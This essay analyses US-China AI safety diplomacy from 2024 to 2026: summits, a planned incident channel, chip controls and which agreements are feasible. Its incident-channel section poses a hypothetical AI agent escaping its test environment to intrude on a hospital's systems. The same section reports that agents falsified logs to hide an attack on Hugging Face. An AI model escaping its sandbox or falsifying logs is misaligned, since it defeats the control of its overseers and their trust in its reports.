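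McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that in talks, the Americans described the greatest shared risks while the Chinese complained about chip controls. In his view, Beijing uses safety talks to get technology that would help it catch up.

Both accounts come from Americans, and both could be right. A government chooses its delegates, so Beijing's decision to send diplomats is some evidence of what it wanted to discuss. But China had no central agency for testing frontier models, so it had few officials who could have matched the American experts. The complaints about chips are also consistent with concern about safety, because a government that cared about both would probably have raised chips at the first official opportunity.

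In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (AI Safety in China) credits the Geneva talks with this statement. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy was wise anyway, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

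The Lima statement is evidence of a shared interest, but it was easy to agree to. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so neither side had to give up anything it valued.

### Unofficial talks and new organisations

Scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western researchers proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. These included copying or improving itself without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. About two and a half years later, China's draft export controls also named self-replication and attack tools, though nobody has shown that the scientists' list influenced the drafters.

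Xiao (2026) says in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that unofficial talks have continued quietly and cover loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and the meaning of basic terms. She has heard many experts on both sides express similar concerns. But people who attend such meetings are more likely than others to think the risks are serious, and hardly any of them can order a company to delay a model.

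China has also lacked an obvious body to send to technical meetings. The China AI Safety and Development Association was created partly to fill that role, and its founders presented it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of institutes, so it presumably cannot commit the government to anything.

The association's weakness is one obstacle. Another is that government testing institutes from several countries left China out when they formed an international network in November 2024, an omission MacCarthy and Schonander regret. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why Beijing should build a powerful testing agency to work with foreigners who exclude it from their own network.

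China has put more effort into an organisation of its own. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which was founded a year later, in the same month as the Shanghai AI conference. Asia Times (2026) reports that at the conference China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South.

China spends money and diplomatic effort on the new organisation, but gains influence over standards and probably more users for Chinese open models. No known membership condition limits what Chinese developers may build. The organisation's founding is good evidence that Beijing wants to influence the rules, but much weaker evidence that it wants them to be strict.

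### From the May summit to the September one

Fear of an American model helped restart the official talks after a two-year gap. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in widely used software. It shared the model with selected organisations so they could strengthen their defences, and the project grew to include 150 organisations in 15 countries. MacCarthy and Schonander write that none of the organisations were Chinese and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

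There were good security reasons for the refusal, but it still shows that Americans, too, will limit a safety benefit to avoid helping a rival. Chinese banks would gain from any repairs to software they share with others, but they couldn't use Mythos to look for flaws in their own software.

When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed (South China Morning Post, 2026). The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, and suggested talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

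The talks took about four months to arrange. By July, officials were planning a September meeting, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). By 21 September, the two sides had discussed AI during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Holding them during trade consultations complicates efforts to keep safety separate from bargaining over chips and tariffs.

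Xi came to Washington a few days later. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident channel before the leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House said the two countries would hold their next high-level exchange on AI by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026).

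Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had agreed to use the dialogue and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). "Misuse" covers Bessent's non-state actors, but it could also cover deepfakes, fraud or American cyber operations against China.

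### How an incident channel could work

Suppose an AI agent in training at an American lab escapes its test environment and enters the computers of a hospital in Shenzhen. The hospital sees an intrusion from American servers, and Chinese officials must decide whether it was an accident, a crime or an American intelligence operation. Xiao worries about this confusion between a malfunction and a deliberate attack. Washington could settle the question in hours by naming the lab, the time and the affected systems, and the hospital could check that account against its own logs.

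Before that message could be sent, the lab would have to notice the escape and tell its own government. Paul Triolo told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He also expects the channel to need some technical staff.

China's four-hour reporting rule for cybersecurity incidents is part of such a system, but it may not apply to a Chinese lab whose agent damages someone else's computers abroad. A short deadline also doesn't help if the lab is unaware of the problem. VOA notes that in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

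The threshold for a notice is harder to agree on than the technology. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to any online system in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a university server without permission but did no damage would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Important warnings could get lost among trivial ones if the threshold is low, but if it is high, the first message might arrive after patients had been hurt.

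The channel is more useful for accidents than for attacks, because a government that ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it. A government could still use the channel to deny responsibility for an attack it hadn't ordered.

According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the US and Chinese governments had not said publicly by 17 November who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. Agreeing to create a channel goes further than declaring a principle, but neither side has yet had to send an embarrassing message through it.

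### What happened in November

Neither government is known to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, with its own delegations and agenda. About a week before the presidents met, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The governments may have held this exchange quietly or postponed it.

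Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump at the start, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it describes no new mechanism.

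Both governments could count this meeting as the exchange they had promised. But the two presidents also had to cover Taiwan, trade and drugs, so they are very unlikely to have compared methods for testing how well a model can hack.

The American account goes further on military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, so that "no major military operation" would begin without a person. Xinhua's account contains only the general call for human control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

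If Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the new understanding would extend the nuclear statement to conventional war. McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons would remain "a class of one" because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI anywhere else. The understanding may not disprove him, because an officer who spends ten seconds approving a plan written by AI is arguably involved in the decision, so both armies could keep nearly all of those advantages.

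The public record of the three summits looks like this:

| Summit | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | "Constructive" exchanges and a government dialogue, with no agenda | Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors |
| **Washington, September** | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel, with another exchange by November |
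| **Shenzhen, November** | More coordination on safety risks and human control of AI | Human involvement in major military decisions |

### APEC and the chip rules

China gained little on AI from the APEC meeting it chaired. Two days before the leaders met, the Chinese chair of APEC's senior officials said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) describes the leaders' final text as a four-year roadmap that includes AI governance.

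But the detailed commitments in that article cover subjects like paperless trade and retraining workers, and all of them are voluntary. *Seguridad energética y cadenas de suministro, claves en la declaración final* (2026), from the Chilean outlet Cooperativa, gives a more convincing description. It reports that the leaders merely praised APEC's efforts to advance discussion of AI, although observers had expected China to push for regulation.

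The thin result isn't good evidence that Beijing lacked interest, because APEC's 21 economies decide by consensus. Trump told the meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But China could support ambitious language at no risk if it expected the Americans to block it.

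The chip dispute better illustrates how Beijing links safety to technology. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A new chip rule took effect on the day the presidents met. Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety, and the Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

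This looks different from Geneva, where the Chinese delegation reportedly brought up chips when the Americans wanted to discuss safety. In November Beijing didn't make its public support for safety cooperation conditional on getting more hardware. But Xi gave up nothing by offering that support, and he may have raised chips in private. He also had a reason to be agreeable. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls and that Trump was its best hope of doing so. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in the analysis of Xi's gains, thinks Beijing's goal was to keep talking and drag things out.

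American officials weren't offering a trade either. Bessent said the United States had to keep its lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump told reporters that the two countries could build safeguards together. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he added that "Whoever wins SI wins", using his abbreviation for super intelligence.

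### Pacing the frontier

The most ambitious proposal of 2026 came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he argued that the leading labs should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed independent evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and eventually global cooperation. He also called for tighter chip controls to preserve the American lead.

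The chip controls follow from his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. On this reasoning, chip controls are a safety measure, because chips that reach China shorten the lead and leave less time for testing.

The same plan is much less appealing to China. China would benefit if American labs had fewer accidents, but it would have to accept staying behind, with the United States deciding how far. It would also get no promise that the United States would use its lead for testing rather than, for example, military AI. A Chinese official could reject the plan while still wanting frontier models to develop more slowly.

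Guo Jiakun replied for the foreign ministry on 14 September that no country or company could solve the problem alone. His statement fit the multilateral approach China had promoted in Shanghai. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, and did not say whether Chinese labs would slow down if American ones did.

Beijing's silence about Amodei's essay is weak evidence that it would use an American pause to catch up. Amodei doesn't speak for Washington, and Trump's opposition to global AI rules means there was no official American offer to match. In an assurance game, a Chinese promise to slow down would make sense only after some visible American restraint. The American government could learn more by offering a specific and limited slowdown than by waiting for Beijing to respond to the essay.

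### Pressure or technical exchange

McGuire doesn't think such an offer would work now. He accepts that both countries want to keep terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon. But he argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind, and will not accept real constraints while it believes it can catch up. He also thinks China's record on arms control is poor. He proposes that the United States keep talking about safety while closing every loophole in the chip controls, until its lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China would then feel threatened by American AI, which would give it a reason to want limits and make it afraid to cheat.

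The plan depends on what Washington would do with such a lead. McGuire admits that China would have little leverage and expects it to settle for "modest constraints" on American AI, but an American government two years ahead may see no reason to accept even those. Pressure could also backfire. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators broadly agree that more curbs will only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency.

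McGuire's main historical example also does not fit his argument well. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that nine months later they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. By this account, a shared scare changed minds, but he treats such a scare as a separate and worse option than pressure. The 2026 talks followed a milder version of the same pattern. They restarted after Mythos alarmed people in both countries, and the plan for an incident channel came two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

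Xiao and her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao are more hopeful, though not about a broad agreement. AI Safety in China quotes Xiao as calling a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She prefers to cooperate on narrow subjects, such as incident communication, exchanges on testing and joint or parallel exercises. Sun wants to bring Britain, France and Russia into the nuclear statement and work out how to assess the risks involved.

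These proposals come from academics, but AI Safety in China considers such academics part of the domestic debate. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and test methods, but she says China wouldn't accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. A testing agreement in which Americans chose all the tests would probably fail for that reason, even if both sides wanted the results.

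MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want something more modest than McGuire's eventual agreement. They propose regular meetings at which government experts compare ways to test models and reduce risks, with no concessions on either side. The meetings would exclude chip controls and American pressure on China to stop releasing open models. Beijing would see such pressure as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry.

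Such an exchange needs little trust because each side adopts only what it finds useful, but for the same reason it can't solve a problem that requires sacrifice. If a safety measure would delay a developer by six months and the developer fears that a rival will skip it, a better description of the measure won't persuade the developer to adopt it. McGuire is more realistic about such problems, but the Brookings proposal better suits what the two governments can do now. According to VOA, McGuire himself told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

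### Which agreements are most likely

The table ranks four possible agreements from most to least likely. The ranking is a judgement based on their costs, how each could be verified, and what Chinese officials and experts have said.

| Agreement | What China would give up | What the United States would give up | What each could verify | Evidence of Chinese interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Incident notices** | Secrecy about failures | The same | The contents of a notice, but not whether the other side stayed silent | Good: Beijing has agreed to a channel |
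| **2. Shared tests** | Little if they share methods, more if foreigners test unreleased models | The same, but its best models are closed | Results for published weights; closed models only with access | Fairly good, mostly from experts |
| **3. Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors** | Some open-weight releases | Less, since its best models are already closed | Whether weights are public, but not whether someone stole them | Mixed |
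| **4. Limits on training** | Some of its chance to catch up | Some or all of its lead | Very little at present | Weak |

Incident notices come first because they would help even two governments that expect to keep racing. Neither would have to slow down, and each would gain protection from an accident in the other's labs. The main drawbacks are embarrassment and the risk of revealing how a system was breached. A Chinese notice about a Chinese model would be much better evidence of shared interest than the agreement to set up the channel.

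China and the United States could start shared testing by each running the same test on its own models and comparing results. This would cost little money, and Bessent and several Chinese experts want exchanges of roughly this kind. American testers can check Chinese results by downloading the weights, but Chinese testers can't do this with Claude or GPT. So Beijing would probably ask for better access to American models, and the Americans would worry about helping a competitor. Tests of a model's cyberattack abilities are especially sensitive because a good test can reveal how to carry out an attack.

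Bessent has said he wants to keep dangerous models from non-state actors. A ban on publishing certain weights would be the easiest of these agreements to verify, since anyone can see whether a model is available to download. It ranks third because it would hurt China more, as China's start-ups depend on open weights much more than the leading American labs do. China's draft export controls would ban sending AI attack tools abroad, which suggests some interest in this goal, but they would also give open-source releases automatic licences.

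An agreement has a better chance if it covers only models that cross a specific danger threshold, such as giving an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. Few developers would lose business by withholding such a model. The two governments could also promise to protect unreleased weights against theft, which would require little sacrifice because companies already want to protect them.

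China and the United States are least likely to agree on limits to training, partly because nearly every version favours one side. If both countries stopped training on the same day, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the pause lasted. A fixed cap on the size of training runs would favour China. A cap of 10²⁶ calculations, for example, would let Chinese labs use five times as much computing power as they used for their largest released models, but would probably hold back American labs.

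McGuire considers any agreement of this kind impossible to verify, which is roughly right today but may not always be. Satellite images can usually reveal a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need access to buildings and records that both countries treat as secret, and neither government is known to have offered it.
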